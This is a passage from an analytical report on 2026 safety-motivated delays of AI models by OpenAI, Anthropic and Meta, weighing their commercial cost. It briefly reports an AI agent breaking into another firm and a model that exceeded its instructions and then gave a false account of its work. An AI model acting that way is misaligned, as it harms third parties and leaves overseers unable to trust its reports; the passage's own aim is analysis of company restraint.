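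A substitute was available the next day. OpenAI upgraded Sol, its cheaper model for everyday work, to GPT-6.1 at its developer conference on 29 September, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Training of the most capable models was paused at the time. Customers with harder tasks could still use GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI released the replacement flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November together with GPT-6.2 Sol (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for a new flagship, depending on the intended October date.

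Both new models carry the Critical rating for cybersecurity. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, and the company extended its monitoring and tightened its filters. In August, the possibility of a Critical rating had slowed a launch, but by November OpenAI was selling a model with that rating for everyday use at a quarter of the flagship's price. A Critical rating no longer kept a model off the market, though OpenAI's safeguards may have improved enough to justify this.

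### Meta's delay of Muse

Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay in mid-September while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown. A company that opposes one has good reason to show that it already waits when necessary. Outsiders would need the planned launch date and the test results to judge whether safety concerns caused the delay, since unfinished engineering can also delay a model.

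### Triggers, substitutes and rivals

None of these delays began with a third-party audit of a company. Incidents prompted OpenAI's two pauses in training and Anthropic's summer pauses. Internal tests or monitoring led to both Astra decisions and Anthropic's spring measures. Outsiders came closest to causing a delay with Amazon's report on Fable 5 and UK AISI's cyber test of Mythos 5, but each was a test of one model. Nolan (2026) links the UK AISI test to Anthropic's decision to pause training, so an outside evaluation did contribute, though partly because it went wrong.

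The companies might have taken some of these steps regardless of their views on slower releases. After its agents broke into another firm, OpenAI needed to repair its research systems, and another attack from the same systems would have been very hard to defend in court. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports the company's position that its new measures were part of a broader tightening as models grew more capable, not simply a reaction to the attack. The Astra decision partly supports this, because Astra was not involved in the attack.

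Customers nearly always had something else to buy. The pauses in training didn't take any product off sale, and Anthropic's other models remained available while Fable 5 was suspended. A company loses fewer sales when it can offer a substitute, especially if most customers can't use everything the strongest model can do. But it still loses technical progress if it also stops training the successor.

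Rivals released models during or just after several of the delays. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI launched Astra. Two days after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which went on sale on 13 October. For the next five weeks, OpenAI's flagship competed with a cheaper model of similar strength. By contrast, no rival set a new record on Epoch AI's index while Fable 5 was suspended.

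### Revenue during the pauses

Press reports suggest that OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales grew very fast in these months. The reports usually give a run rate, which scales up current revenue to a full year. The Business Times reported on 13 August that OpenAI's run rate was above $40 billion. On 29 September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. None of these figures is audited revenue, and the two for OpenAI may not measure quite the same thing.

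Even if they are right, they don't show that the pauses cost nothing. The revenue came from models already on sale, while a pause in training delays revenue from a future model. Measuring the cost would require knowing what the company would have earned without the pause, which nobody can observe.

Astra also launched between the dates of the two OpenAI figures. If it brought in $10 billion of the roughly $30 billion increase, each week of delay would have cost OpenAI about $190 million in sales, even if its run rate was rising during the delay. Fast growth can therefore make a delay more expensive, because the company is waiting for a larger sum.

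Anthropic's figure is no better as evidence about the suspension of Fable 5. A run rate measured at the end of July doesn't include the sales lost in June, and it can't show how many customers switched to a competitor during those 19 days and stayed there.

Revenue is also a poor measure of a company's technical position. At a run rate of $40 billion, the estimated computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack equals about 50 minutes to a little over three hours of sales. OpenAI's two pauses matter more when compared with the best model's typical lead of seven weeks, because they lasted 25 days in total, or about half that time. Some training continued in August, so OpenAI probably lost less than 25 days of progress overall, though its largest run may have lost more.

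The pauses don't seem to have deterred investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had postponed its public listing until the following year, while Anthropic was days from its stock market debut. Many things could have caused the postponement, so it isn't good evidence of how the pauses affected the company.

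### Did the companies give up a real advantage?

On one reading, the companies gave up something valuable. OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run, which was meant for future versions of Astra, and so delayed the models it would need to stay ahead. Anthropic stopped most work on new product features for part of the spring, though no scandal required it to. These cases support this reading because they slowed the next generation of models and products, where a competitor could gain ground. The information about both cases comes from the companies themselves.

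The other reading is that the companies waited when waiting would do them little commercial harm. GPT-6.1 Astra fits this reading best. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold the model, and it had a cheaper new model on sale a day later. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it claimed that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at a twentieth of the cost. OpenAI chose which results to publicise, but if this one is representative, the company stayed competitive despite the cancellation.

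OpenAI cancelled the release the day before its annual developer conference, and then had no new flagship model to compete with Argon for five weeks. It could have released the model with a warning and fixed it later, as software companies often do.

The pauses in training fall somewhere between the two readings. They slowed OpenAI's most advanced work, but the company needed secure systems before it could safely continue. Anthropic lost sales when Fable 5 was suspended, but it opposed the suspension, which is therefore evidence of the government's power rather than the company's restraint.

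Astra's delay before September is the hardest case to explain as a small sacrifice. Astra was OpenAI's strongest model and came from its largest training run, and OpenAI sold no other model of similar ability. The company still held it back when the model reached a preset threshold in OpenAI's own tests. But the wait after the announcement lasted less than four weeks, and OpenAI alone decided when the safeguards were good enough to end it.
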